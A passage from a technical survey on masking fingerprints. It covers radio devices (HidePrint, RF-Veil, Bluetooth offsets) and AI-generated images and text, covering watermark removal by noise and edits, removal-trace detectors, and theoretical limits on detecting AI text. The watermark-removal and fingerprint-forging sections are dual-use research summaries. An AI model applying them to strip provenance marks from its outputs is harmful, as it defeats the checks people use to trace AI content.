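The amount of noise the manufacturer could add is also limited. Givehchian and colleagues suggest that devices could mask I/Q flaws in a similar way, provided the total error stays below 5% of the signal's strength. HidePrint's noise is 2.8% at s = 0.02 but 7.1% at s = 0.05 (own calculation), so the stronger setting would exceed the limit even without counting the hardware's own errors.

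### Rotating the phases in Wi-Fi

A Wi-Fi radio can mask its I/Q imbalance without adding noise. Wi-Fi divides its channel into many narrow *subcarriers* and sends a known symbol on each at the start of every frame. The receiver uses these symbols to measure how far the path has weakened and rotated each subcarrier. The I/Q imbalance leaves small phase errors that form a characteristic curve across the subcarriers. In *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* (2020), Abanto-Leon, Bäuml and colleagues used this curve to tell apart five phones of the same model with 96.5% accuracy.

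Their mask, RF-Veil, rotates each subcarrier by a random angle. For subcarrier k, the receiver gets

y = h × e^(jz) × x + w

where x is the known symbol, h the combined effect of the hardware and the path, z the random angle and w noise. The angle stays the same for the whole frame. The receiver therefore treats the rotation as part of the path and corrects for it when it reads the data, without needing any new software. An eavesdropper measures a curve that includes the random angles.

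A phase rotation doesn't change the strength of the signal or the noise, so in theory the SNR loss is zero. Abanto-Leon and colleagues measured no difference in connection speed at distances up to 20 m and with modulations up to 64-QAM. RF-Veil therefore doesn't degrade clean links as HidePrint does. But it works only because Wi-Fi receivers measure the phase of every subcarrier before they read the data, and it doesn't hide flaws that appear elsewhere in the signal.

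Simple random rotations protect a phone for only a few seconds. When the rotation angles were symmetric about zero, Abanto-Leon and colleagues recovered the original curve to within about 1° by averaging 10,000 frames, which took about ten seconds to collect. Around 2,000 frames were enough for a good estimate. Averaging reveals the fingerprint because symmetric rotations make the average measured value smaller but leave its angle unchanged.

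RF-Veil therefore gives each subcarrier a nonzero average rotation. The recovered curve was then wrong by about 13°, and collecting more frames did not help. But if those averages stay fixed, the phone has only replaced one stable curve with another. Givehchian and colleagues object that an attacker may still identify the phone without recovering its original fingerprint. The phone also has to keep changing the averages to prevent tracking from one day to the next.

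An access point that shares a secret key with the phone can reproduce the random angles and subtract them, so it can still recognise the phone. Oligeri and Sciancalepore propose a similar arrangement for HidePrint.

Rotating subcarriers can also help forge a fingerprint. Abanto-Leon and colleagues captured a single packet from a victim's device and adjusted another radio until its curve matched. An access point that relied on the curve accepted this radio as the victim's device from every position they tried in the 2.4 GHz band. The forgery also worked through 30 cm of reinforced concrete, though less often.

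### Jamming and calculated changes

Some devices, such as old sensors whose software nobody can change, cannot mask themselves. *Preventing Radio Fingerprinting through Low-Power Jamming* (Irfan, Sciancalepore and Oligeri, 2025) instead uses a second device to send a weak jamming signal while the first one transmits. A July 2024 version of the paper called this method friendly jamming. The owner doesn't have to alter the sensor, but somebody has to buy, place and power the jammer. Abanto-Leon and colleagues consider the need for such extra devices a drawback because it makes protection costly and hard to extend to many users.

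A jammer's effect also depends on where everyone is. HidePrint's noise travels with the signal and weakens at the same rate, so its strength relative to the signal is the same wherever the eavesdropper is. Jamming noise comes from a different place, so its relative strength varies. If the eavesdropper and the intended receiver are equally far from the transmitter, but the eavesdropper is twice as far from the jammer, the eavesdropper gets only a quarter of the receiver's jamming power in open space (own calculation). The jammer then disturbs the link it is supposed to protect more than it disturbs the eavesdropper.

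A transmitter can also calculate its mask instead of drawing it at random. Its designer needs a classifier that resembles the eavesdropper's to work out which small change to the signal most reduces the score the classifier gives the true radio. Such a change can use less power than random noise for the same effect, because no power goes into variations that the classifier ignores. The saving depends on guessing the classifier correctly. For example, a change calculated to fool a network that uses histograms may not affect an eavesdropper who recognises devices by their frequency offset.

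## What a receiver recovers once it expects the noise

The eavesdropper that HidePrint defeated had learned to recognise the ten radios from clean recordings only. If phones began to add noise, eavesdroppers would soon find out and could collect masked signals to train on. A more realistic opponent is therefore a *noise-aware verifier*, which has trained on masked examples or otherwise allows for the masking. Oligeri and Sciancalepore also tested such verifiers, and some recovered much of what the noise had hidden.

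### Training on masked signals

In the closed test, they trained ResNet-18 on cable recordings of all ten radios at all six levels of Gaussian noise, from 0 to 0.05, and held out a fifth of the pictures for testing. The network identified the right radio for about 66% of the masked pictures. Over the same noise levels, the network trained on clean pictures averaged about 13% (own calculation), barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

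Oligeri and Sciancalepore argue that the mask still hides the radios, because the network misidentifies about 35% of the pictures, and a larger share for six of the ten radios. An eavesdropper who had to act on a single picture would make many mistakes. But they call this 35% a false-positive ratio, which can mislead. The errors spread over nine wrong candidates, so on average the network attributes only about 4% of other radios' pictures to any one radio (own calculation).

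They also write that adding noisy examples to the training data gives the eavesdropper no advantage. The rise from 13% to 66% contradicts this, and it contradicts their claim of protection in all scenarios much more clearly than the 16% over the air did.

The conditions favoured the eavesdropper, who had the necessary labelled recordings of every radio at every noise level, which somebody tracking strangers would struggle to get. As with the clean signals, the training and test pictures also came from the same recordings, which probably raised the accuracy.

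The eavesdropper did worse in the open test. An autoencoder trained on both clean and masked pictures of one radio accepted about two-thirds of the pictures from other radios. It had to reconstruct six versions of the same cloud, so its errors varied more, which probably raised the threshold for accepting a picture. Its training also included no pictures from other radios, so it could not learn what distinguished its target. Someone using it to search for one phone in a crowd would get frequent false alarms.

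For over-the-air signals, Oligeri and Sciancalepore trained a separate autoencoder for each noise level and tested it at that level. Accuracy was 81% without noise, 73% at 0.01 and 64% at 0.02. This verifier was mediocre even on clean signals, but the noise lowered its accuracy by only 17 percentage points. In the closed test over the air, the accuracy of the network trained on clean signals had fallen by 80 points.

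### Telling chosen receivers the noise level

A radio may want some receivers to recognise it, for example when an office network uses the fingerprint to check that a device is genuine. Oligeri and Sciancalepore propose *selective radio fingerprint disclosure* for this purpose. Each radio shares a secret number, the seed, with the receivers that may recognise it. Time runs in slots, and for each slot both sides calculate

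noise level = H(seed, slot number) mod M

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns the seed and the slot number into a number that outsiders cannot predict. The remainder after dividing that number by M, the number of available noise levels, selects the level. The two clocks only need to agree on the current slot.

The receiver then uses a network trained for the levels the radios are using at that moment. In 100 simulated runs with the recorded signals, its accuracy was above 96%, compared with 66% for the eavesdropper who did not know the levels.

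The conference version presents selective disclosure as a new technique, but Abanto-Leon and colleagues had already built a form of it into RF-Veil in 2020. HidePrint gives its receiver only the strength of the noise, so the receiver cannot subtract the individual random values as RF-Veil's can. RF-Veil also changes its angles with every frame to stop an attacker from replaying a captured frame to impersonate the phone.

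The secret level may protect less than the gap between 66% and 96% suggests. If the radios in the simulation used different levels, as the scheme implies, the receiver could tell some of them apart by the width of their clouds. With six levels, a receiver that recognised only the level, not the hardware, would identify the right radio about half the time (own calculation).

It is unclear how much of that width the histogram pictures preserve. If they lose most of it, the eavesdropper in the 66% test lacked an easily measured clue. On a link with an SNR of 15 dB, noise of 0.02 widens the cloud by about 1.3%, and noise of 0.03 widens it by 2.8%. An eavesdropper can estimate the width to within about 0.2% from 100,000 samples (own calculation). As long as the other noise on the link stays steady, that is precise enough to work out the added noise level and choose the matching network without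 knowing the seed.

The six tested levels also include zero, so a radio that drew from all six would send an unmasked signal in about one slot in six. Even a verifier trained on clean signals could recognise the radio in those slots.

Preparing the receiver also takes more work than Oligeri and Sciancalepore estimate. They count 210 networks to train for ten radios and six levels, but if each radio draws its level independently, there are about 60 million combinations. Training one recogniser for each radio at each level would be more practical, since it requires only 60 (own calculation).

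### A confused classifier or lost information

Recognition can fail because the mask has destroyed the difference between two radios, so no verifier could find it. It can also fail when the difference remains but the masked pictures look unlike the ones the verifier trained on. In that case, retraining the verifier can fix the problem.

A simple rule gives an idea of how much information the noise destroys. Suppose that the samples of two radios differ on average by a fixed distance d, and that independent noise with standard deviation s scatters each sample. Averaging n samples reduces the random error to s ÷ √n, so the difference stands out from the noise by

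separation = d × √n ÷ s

On a link with an SNR of 15 dB, the noise has a standard deviation s of about 0.126 in each of I and Q. If d is 0.002, a single sample has a separation of 0.016, which is too small to be useful. A picture made from 100,000 samples has a separation of 5.03, which is large enough to leave little doubt. Adding HidePrint's noise of 0.02 reduces this to 4.97 (own calculation).

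The same holds for other values of d. A loss of 0.1 dB raises the noise power by 2.3%, which raises s by about 1% and lowers the separation by about the same amount. To compensate, the eavesdropper has to record 2.3% more signal, which adds about 0.01 seconds to the 0.4 seconds that one picture takes (own calculation).

Such a small loss of information can hardly explain why accuracy over the air fell from 96% to 16%. Mismatch between training and test data probably explains most of the drop (own inference). The noise-aware results support this, since accuracy recovered to 66% when the network trained on masked pictures and to 96% when the receiver also knew the noise level. But the pictures came from the same recordings, so we cannot tell from these figures exactly how much of the radio's own fingerprint survived.

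The rule assumes that d stays constant and that the noise adds to the signal, averages zero and is independent from one sample to the next. It describes a shift of the whole cloud, but noise blurs the fine details of a cloud's shape more than its position, so some of those details may be lost. At 15 dB, however, the existing noise is six times as strong as the mask and has already blurred those details. The mask could destroy more on a much cleaner link.

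A neural network's failure to identify a device is weak evidence that the information is gone, because a better network might succeed. In their Bluetooth study, Givehchian and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating what the best possible attacker could do. This attacker knows the masking method and its settings, calculates how probable each measured frequency offset would be for every candidate device, and picks the device for which it is most probable. No other method that uses the same measurements can be right more often on average, so if this attacker fails, the measurements are uninformative.

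### Pooling pictures of one radio

The 66% applies to a single picture, and an eavesdropper can usually collect more than one. If it classifies 51 pictures of the same radio, and each answer independently has a 66% chance of being right, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time. Recording 51 pictures takes about 20 seconds of signal, or about 640 kilobytes of data (own calculation). Fewer pictures would be enough if the wrong answers are spread over several radios, because the correct radio then only needs more votes than any other.

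Oligeri and Sciancalepore also considered pooling and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They calculate that with six pictures the intended receiver is right more than 99% of the time, and the eavesdropper about 66% of the time. But their figures seem to count a three-three tie as a failure, which puts the eavesdropper at a disadvantage when the number of pictures is even. The eavesdropper's success rate would be 78% with five pictures and 82% with seven (own calculation).

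Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Pictures recorded within a few seconds share reflections, temperature and often noise level, so a mistake in one tends to recur in the next. If the 51 pictures came from three time slots, and all the pictures in each slot gave the same answer, the eavesdropper would in effect have only three votes and would be right about 73% of the time (own calculation).

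Pooling pictures can even make identification worse for some radios. Some radios resemble each other, and the network's accuracy varies around the 66% average. If it recognised a particular radio in only 40% of its pictures, the right answer would win a majority of 51 votes just 7% of the time (own calculation), and collecting more pictures would make the eavesdropper more confident in the wrong radio.

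To limit pooling, Oligeri and Sciancalepore suggest that the radio change its seed every three rounds. After three pictures, the intended receiver is right 99.5% of the time and the eavesdropper 73% (own calculation). But a new seed protects the radio only if everything else that links its transmissions changes too. An unchanged address or an uninterrupted transmission would reveal that earlier and later pictures come from the same radio, and the eavesdropper could then combine them. New noise levels might even help it, because they make the same mistake less likely to recur.

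### A mask that withstands averaging

The Bluetooth mask keeps its random shift constant between address changes, so a receiver can't average the shift out by pooling packets sent under one address. Givehchian and colleagues found that the measured frequency offset of an unmasked device typically varies by about 320 Hz from packet to packet. Averaging divides this error by the square root of the number of packets. At four packets a second, the error is about 21 Hz after a minute and 5 Hz after 15 minutes (own calculation).

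The eavesdropper can therefore measure the masked offset very precisely. But more packets do not remove the random shift, so n in the rule above is the number of fresh shifts, not packets. A day has only 96 of these, around only three different centres. With the published settings, averaging a day's offsets leaves an error of about 24 kHz, more than twice the 9 kHz by which devices typically differ (own calculation, ignoring the cut-off that keeps the signal within the Bluetooth standard).

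The distribution from which the device draws its shifts also matters. If all shifts within a fixed range are equally likely, the device sometimes lands on an offset that no other candidate could reach, which identifies it at once. A bell-shaped distribution makes such extremes rarer, but confuses the attacker less in a short observation. Givehchian and colleagues therefore use a bell-shaped distribution for the frequent shifts and equal probabilities for the rare changes to its centre.

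UC San Diego's press release, *A Simple Firmware Update Completely Hides a Device's Bluetooth Fingerprint*, slightly overstates the result, because the best possible attacker still did better than guessing after a day. The researchers also tested the mask on a real chip. With about 19 other devices nearby, a simpler attacker identified the unmasked chip after ten packets, but neither that attacker nor the best possible one identified the masked chip in 24 hours. Protection improves as more of the surrounding devices mask their signals, so the first users benefit least.

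### Preparing for calculated changes

A calculated mask works by confusing a classifier, and it can work even against one its designer does not know. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten LoRa devices in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*. They caused a network to misclassify 81.7% of packets with almost no prior knowledge of it.

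An eavesdropper can prepare for such changes by looking at the signal differently. Yuan and Sahay (2025) simulated this in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, using Wi-Fi signals recorded from 30 transmitters. The eavesdropper only had to decide whether a signal came from one of five trusted devices. It trained on four days of recordings and was right about 88% of the time on recordings from a fifth day. The transmitter then altered the known sequence at the start of each frame but not the data that followed, using the intended receiver's network to calculate the change. The intended receiver used a second network to filter out the change.

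An eavesdropper who did not expect the change fell to 30% accuracy under one version of the attack and 20% under a stronger one. Yuan and Sahay then gave the eavesdropper a spectrogram instead of raw samples. The changes mostly affected the highest or lowest frequencies, while the eavesdropper's network relied mainly on the middle ones. Accuracy levelled off near 80% when that network had a different design from the receiver's, but the stronger attack still reduced it to 60% when the designs were the same.

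These figures overstate the eavesdroppers' success, because roughly three-quarters of the test signals from familiar devices belonged to one of the two groups (own calculation from the published error rates). If the altered signals had the same mix, an eavesdropper that always guessed the larger group would have done almost as well as the one that scored 80%, and better than the one that scored 60%. The spectrogram clearly prevented most of the damage, but the result shows little about whether the eavesdropper could have named a particular device.

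The advantage also disappears when the transmitter knows about the spectrogram. Yuan and Sahay recalculated the changes for this eavesdropper, and its accuracy dropped again as the changes grew stronger. The outcome with calculated masks depends largely on who knows more about the other's method. A transmitter can add random noise without knowing the classifier, but an eavesdropper can learn what that noise looks like from examples.

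### Combining several measurements

A verifier can also combine measurements, so that a mask has to disguise all of them. HidePrint and the Bluetooth mask each disguise only some.

AirCatch, the detector for hidden tracking tags, uses five measurements of frequency offset. Mishra and colleagues take one over the whole packet and one for each possible pair of successive bits (00, 11, 10 and 01). Bluetooth sends 0 and 1 as slightly different frequencies, and each device makes its own small error when it moves from one to the other. With these measurements, a random forest distinguished tags of the same brand with about 85.5% accuracy. The ten-dollar receiver did as well as a laboratory one. Training and test data came from different parts of the same one-hour recording, so the figure does not show how well recognition works on another day.

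AirCatch can detect a stalker's tag without identifying it. It looks for many short-lived identifiers with nearly the same frequency measurements, and raises an alarm if such a group persists for 40 minutes. A tag that changes its identifier with every message therefore gives AirCatch more evidence of its presence. Mishra and colleagues tested tags that transmitted at intervals of between 2 and 60 seconds during two commutes and a car journey, and AirCatch detected them in every case. It raised no false alarms on the journeys without a tag or in almost three hours at an airport.

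The lack of false alarms depends on the threshold for how tightly the measurements must cluster. A slightly lower threshold produced a false alarm at the airport, and a higher one missed tags on the car journey. Mishra and colleagues compared the thresholds on the same recordings they used for the reported result, so errors could be more common in new places.

A tag that deliberately varied its frequency would shift all five measurements by the same amount and break up the cluster. But the detector could cancel the shift by subtracting one measurement from another, which would leave the device's characteristic errors at the bit changes (own inference). The AirCatch experiments do not show whether those differences alone would be distinctive enough to recognise a tag.

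## What must hold for masking to work on images and text

The radio experiments suggest that four conditions must hold for masking to succeed. The signature must lie in variation that doesn't matter to the task, so that changing it does the user no harm. The masker must be able to alter that variation. The verifier must be unable to retrain on masked examples or pool many outputs, and the test must not depend on a secret. Even HidePrint did not meet all four, since a retrained network recovered much of what the noise had hidden.

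### Room for harmless changes

A demodulator discards small errors in the signal, but every altered pixel in a picture reaches the viewer. The eye overlooks small errors, especially in busy areas such as foliage. The damage therefore grows gradually, and people disagree about when it starts to matter.

Text consists only of its characters, which arrive exactly as sent, so a masker can't distort it slightly and has to change the wording. A synonym that makes no difference in a travel blog may change an obligation in a contract.

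Some texts allow more choice of wording than others. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) describes a watermark that hides a customer or session number in the choice of words. The watermark was less reliable in very short texts from some chat models, because these models often had only one likely next word. A prompt with a single correct answer in a fixed format leaves no room for a watermark and nothing to mask.

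### Access to the signature

A phone can mask its signal before sending it, but someone masking an image has only the finished file, and ordinary editing often leaves the watermark intact. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes pixel watermarks that survive recompression and format conversion, and weaken only when processing substantially disturbs the frequencies that carry them.

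In text, the masker can change any word but does not know how many changes are enough. The watermark of Janas and colleagues encodes a 24-bit number as 127 bits and writes one bit into each of the first 127 tokens (words or parts of words). The verifier compares the recovered bits with a secret codebook, and the extra bits make it possible to find the right entry even if 17 bits are wrong.

Error correction has a limit. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves that if an attacker effectively randomises more than half of the encoded bits, no watermark can both survive and avoid flagging unmarked content. The proof assumes that each bit is corrupted independently. A randomised bit is still right half the time, so for a 127-bit sequence the limit corresponds to about 32 wrong bits (own calculation). The result does not address whether the text would still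 be usable after such an attack.

### Verifiers that retrain

Retraining helps image verifiers too, but it may give them a different kind of evidence. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) tested whether watermark removal itself leaves a trace. They trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods on processed and unprocessed pictures. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, each detector recognised at least 99% of the processed pictures. They also standardised file formats and tested the effect of ordinary edits, so that the detectors could not simply rely on such differences.

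In a separate test of five methods, only one of 750 pictures lost its watermark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped the trace detector. The researchers then altered the output of one method specifically to fool a fixed detector. This worked for 99.97% of the pictures, but a newly trained detector separated the altered pictures perfectly from unprocessed ones. Retraining had also helped the verifier with HidePrint.

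But these detectors recognise only the removal method. Its trace is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show which model made the picture. Goonatilake and Ateniese worked with watermarks that nobody can efficiently distinguish from ordinary variation without the key. Without that key, no efficient test can tell whether the removal tool started from a marked or an unmarked picture of the same kind. The detectors also had labelled examples of each method, so the results don't show how well they would recognise an unfamiliar one.

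Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that removal need not leave such traces. An ideal remover would keep a picture's content and redraw all the remaining detail by sampling from the distribution of unmarked pictures, making the result statistically identical to an unmarked picture. None of the methods they tested came close.

### Secrets that protect the test

A masker can calculate a change that fools the verifier if the verifier has no secret, as in ordinary radio fingerprinting. A secret key removes this advantage. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) proves that, for an ideal image watermark whose pattern is truly random to outsiders, no attacker can do better than one who adds white noise.

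An attacker who can submit pictures to the detector may learn the watermark's secret from the answers. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) counters this with a watermark that combines a fixed secret with a part that changes. It proves that the detector's answers depend, for practical purposes, only on the changing part, so an attacker learns nothing from them about the fixed secret.

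Keeping the provider's key secret prevents the masker from targeting the mark directly. The masker can still add noise to the whole picture, and with enough noise the provider can't detect the mark even with the key.

### How much noise hides an image watermark

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, calculated how much noise is enough. Their method converts a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and adds Gaussian noise to each number. An image model then rebuilds a clean picture from the noisy list. Suppose that the watermark moves the representation by a distance of at most D, and that the noise has standard deviation s in every number. For any detector with false-positive rate a,

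share of marked pictures missed ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − D/s)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula comes from considering the best-informed detector possible, one that has the key and exact copies of the picture with and without the mark. It only has to decide which of the two the noisy list came from, and all the useful evidence lies along the line between them. Measured along this line in standard deviations of the noise, unmarked pictures scatter around 0 and marked ones around D/s. To flag only 1% of unmarked pictures, the detector must set its threshold at 2.33, so it misses every marked picture that falls below that. Rebuilding the picture can't restore the lost evidence, because the image model works only from the noisy list.

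The published proof divides by s² in several lines where the theorem divides by s. The theorem is right, since dividing a distance by s expresses it in standard deviations.

The table gives the minimum share missed at a 1% false-positive rate and the number of pictures a verifier would have to pool to reach each ratio if a single picture had D/s = 1 (own calculation).

| D/s | Marked pictures missed, at least | Pictures pooled |
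|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1 |
| 2 | 63% | 4 |
| 3 | 25% | 9 |
| 4 | 5% | 16 |

Pooling pictures makes the mark easier to detect because the mark shifts every picture the same way, while the noise differs each time. As with the radio samples, the separation grows with the square root of the number of pictures. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the general theory for combining such tests. It comes from research on hiding one person's data with noise, where repeated noisy answers pose the same problem. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019), from the same field, shows that several independently noised answers reveal as much as a single answer with less noise.

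Pooling 16 pictures therefore lowers the guaranteed share of misses from 91% of single pictures to 5% of groups. A real detector may miss more, because it would need to know that the pictures share a source and how the mark changed each one. A provider that gives every picture a different mark makes pooling harder, unless the verifier can work out each mark from the key.

The theorem also requires a lot of noise, even for a faint watermark. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. If a watermark changes each value by about 1% of its range, then D, which combines the changes across the whole picture, is about 8.9 times the range of a single value. Reaching D/s = 1 by adding noise directly to the pixels would leave no recognisable picture (own calculation).

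The representation therefore has to shrink the mark while keeping the picture. Rounding the colour values erases a mark that sits in their last digits. A linear representation that keeps one number in 48 would shrink a random mark about sevenfold (own calculation), while most of a natural picture's content can survive. For the neural networks used in practice, Zhao and colleagues know of no useful general limit on D, and a provider could design a mark that the network magnifies. But real detectors usually lack the unmarked original, and the one that Zhao and colleagues compared with their formula missed more marks than the minimum the formula guarantees.

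The theorem does not strictly cover variational autoencoders, a type of image network whose noise depends on the picture. It also offers little against semantic watermarks, which change overall features of the picture, such as its composition. These watermarks have a large D, so the noise needed to hide them would also destroy much of the content.

A second theorem, on quality, shows that if the image model can restore a noisy unmarked picture to within a certain distance of the original, it can almost always do the same for a marked one. For example, if it fails for one unmarked picture in 10,000, it fails for at most 2.7% of marked ones at D/s = 1 (own calculation from the published formula). But a model that blurs unmarked pictures may blur marked ones just as much.

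### Editing until the mark is gone

Noise doesn't work on text, but a masker can make many small edits instead. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, these edits remove any watermark from text or images, even if the masker knows neither the key nor the scheme.

The attacker starts with a marked answer and changes a small part of it. If the new version answers the prompt at least as well, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries again. After enough accepted changes, the answer no longer depends on the original, so it is also unrelated to the key. The detector then flags it no more often than unmarked text.

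The proof's two main assumptions are that the attacker has a reliable judge of quality and an editing tool that preserves quality reasonably often. Repeated edits must also be able to turn any good answer into any other, with every version in between also good, and the result must stop depending on the original answer after a practical number of edits.

The basic form of the theorem gives a success rate of about (1 − a)/2, where a is again the false-positive rate, so the success rate is about 45% when a is 10%. The rate is halved because the basic form makes its assumptions only for answers of at least median quality. If the assumptions also hold for almost all weaker answers, the success rate approaches 1 − a.

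The result preserves quality but not meaning. A student who wants an essay without a watermark may accept a different essay that would get the same grade, but someone who needs the original argument may not.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the assumptions will become easier to satisfy as models improve, because judging an answer should be no harder than writing one. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested this on text and found both assumptions doubtful. They asked people to compare 795 edited texts with the originals, then checked how well automatic judges agreed with them. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, scored 77% on F1, which reflects both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected edits, and such mistakes accumulate over hundreds of edits.

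They also took two answers to the same prompt, edited one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two original answers the edited text came from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests. The proof requires the edited text to be independent of its starting point, and these edits did not achieve that.

This weakens the guarantee more than it protects the watermark. Two stories can still be easy to tell apart by their plots after a pattern in the wording has disappeared (own inference). The attacks removed the watermark in about 26% of cases, or 10% when people also had to judge the quality unchanged.

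Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether small edits can turn any good answer into any other while keeping the quality high. Changing *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would produce muddled mixtures of both along the way. Good answers may therefore form separate groups, though larger edits or temporary losses of quality could make it possible to move between them.

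The experiments covered three watermarks and relied on ten volunteer reviewers, most with a scientific or technical background. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so the 77% is weak evidence of how well newer models would do. Speed was another obstacle, since one kind of whole-document edit took 213 seconds per step.

### When two sources write alike

A verifier also has trouble telling two sources apart if they produce nearly the same texts. The *total variation distance* (TV) measures how different the sources are. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text from the set. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. When both sources are equally likely, the best possible detector is wrong in a fraction (1 − TV)/2 of cases, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains.

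Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, express the limit through AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.1, no detector can exceed 0.595, and at a TV of 0.5 none can exceed 0.875 (own calculation). Keeping false positives low requires a larger TV. A detector that catches 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human ones needs a TV of at least 0.89.

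Sadasivan and colleagues expect better models to write more like people, which would reduce the total variation distance between human and AI text and make detection harder. Their evidence came from small artificial examples and four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the calculation possible, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order of the groups. This discards most differences in wording, so the true distance could be much larger.

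The formula applies to any two sources, including two AI models, so it also limits how accurate attribution can be. But the models of 2024 gave very different answers. Sun and colleagues achieved 97.1% accuracy with five of them, which implies an average TV of at least 0.96 between two models' answers to the test prompts (own calculation, assuming equal numbers of answers). A watermark can also raise TV to nearly 1, and rewording can lower it again.

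Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a verifier often has more than one text, since a social network account may have hundreds of posts. If the two sources differ at all, the total variation (TV) distance between collections of their texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed to tell the sources apart rises roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text, so halving that distance requires about four times as many texts.

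Suppose two models differ only in how often they use a certain phrase, one in 55% of its answers and the other in 45%. Their total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and a verifier who sees one answer identifies the model correctly 55% of the time. A verifier who checks whether most answers contain the phrase is right about 84% of the time with 101 independent answers and about 98% with 401 (own calculation). A mask that makes two models' styles more similar but not identical therefore protects a single post better than a whole account.

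The calculation assumes independent texts and a verifier who knows how often each source uses the phrase. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that both sides of the debate assume known distributions. A teacher with one essay by an unfamiliar student doesn't know the distribution and has no additional samples. Successive sentences in an essay also depend on one another, so a longer text may provide less evidence than several separate ones.

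Mixed authorship also weakens the evidence. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives detection limits for machine text that is partly human-like. Under its formula, if half the material is human-like, a detector needs about four times as much text for the same guarantee (own calculation).

### Measuring what masking costs

All these results depend on what counts as an equally useful output. For radio, bit errors show directly whether the message arrived, but they don't always reveal a loss of margin. A masked phone and an unmasked one may both deliver every bit next to the router, but the masked phone may lose its connection sooner as its owner walks away.

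Researchers often measure image damage by the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR). With colour values between 0 and 1,

PSNR in dB = −10 × log₁₀(average squared difference)

A typical error of 1% gives a PSNR of 40 dB, and one of about 3% gives 30 dB (own calculation). But PSNR averages the errors and doesn't show where they are. If masking alters one number-plate character that occupies 20 by 20 pixels of a 512 by 512 picture, the PSNR can still be 34 dB with every value in that area wrong by half its range (own calculation). PSNR and SSIM, a common measure of structural similarity, also respond weakly to blur. Zhao and colleagues found that one type of image network scored better on both measures although its pictures looked more blurred.

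LPIPS instead compares a neural network's responses to the two pictures, which usually matches human perception better. Goonatilake and Ateniese used it to decide whether a picture had stayed close enough to its source. Human preference is a separate test, because people may prefer a rebuilt face that no longer resembles the person.

Measures of text quality can conflict even more. Sadasivan and colleagues had a language model reword passages up to five times. Accuracy on a question-answering test fell only from 97% to 95.5%, but human raters gave 70% of the reworded passages a high mark for preserving the content. *Perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 5.2 to 8.7. Higher perplexity suggests less natural wording, but it doesn't measure whether the text is still correct.

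| Output | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Bit errors | Lost range, slower connections |
| Image | PSNR | Blur, small but important details |
| Image | LPIPS | A changed name, number or identity |
| Image | Human preference | Attractive but unfaithful changes |
| Text | Similarity score | A missing "not", a wrong figure |
| Text | Task success | Errors that do not affect the task |
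| Text | Factual accuracy | Changed emphasis, tone or argument |

Automatic judges of text can also miss a loss of quality. In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, an automatic judge approved every edit, but human reviewers found the final text worse in about 60% of the cases they checked where the watermark was gone. The reviewers rated fluency, style, coherence and relevance to the prompt but did not systematically check facts, so a reworded medical leaflet with the wrong dose could pass such a review.

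## Natural fingerprints in generated images

Natural fingerprints in generated images are the closest AI counterpart to radio fingerprints. Most lie in details too fine for a viewer to notice, so a person can often disturb them without spoiling the picture. Whether this masking works depends largely on what the verifier and the masker know about each other, as it does with HidePrint.

### Why generators leave traces

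An image generator runs every picture through the same series of calculations, so its small errors recur across pictures. Many generators start with a coarse grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps to the full size of the picture. This *upsampling* causes some of the errors. In one common method, each step inserts zeros between the existing values and fills the gaps with a filter whose weights the generator learned in training. If a plain grey area has the value 100 everywhere and the filter's central weight is 1.02 instead of 1, the enlarged row becomes 102, 100, 102, 100 (own calculation). The stripe is practically invisible, but it repeats every two pixels, which produces a peak in the picture's frequency spectrum.

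Training also makes each generator slightly different. Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time, in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one that makes pictures and one that tries to tell them from photographs. A generator's final weights depend on its random starting values and on every training step, so two runs can produce equally good generators that process their pictures differently.

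Very small differences in training are enough to give a GAN's images a distinct fingerprint. Yu and colleagues trained one type of GAN on ten sets of 100,000 photographs. The sets differed from a common base set by as little as one photograph and as much as all of them. A classifier identified the source of 99.5% of the generated faces. It could not tell two copies apart only when they had the same training data and the same random initialization.

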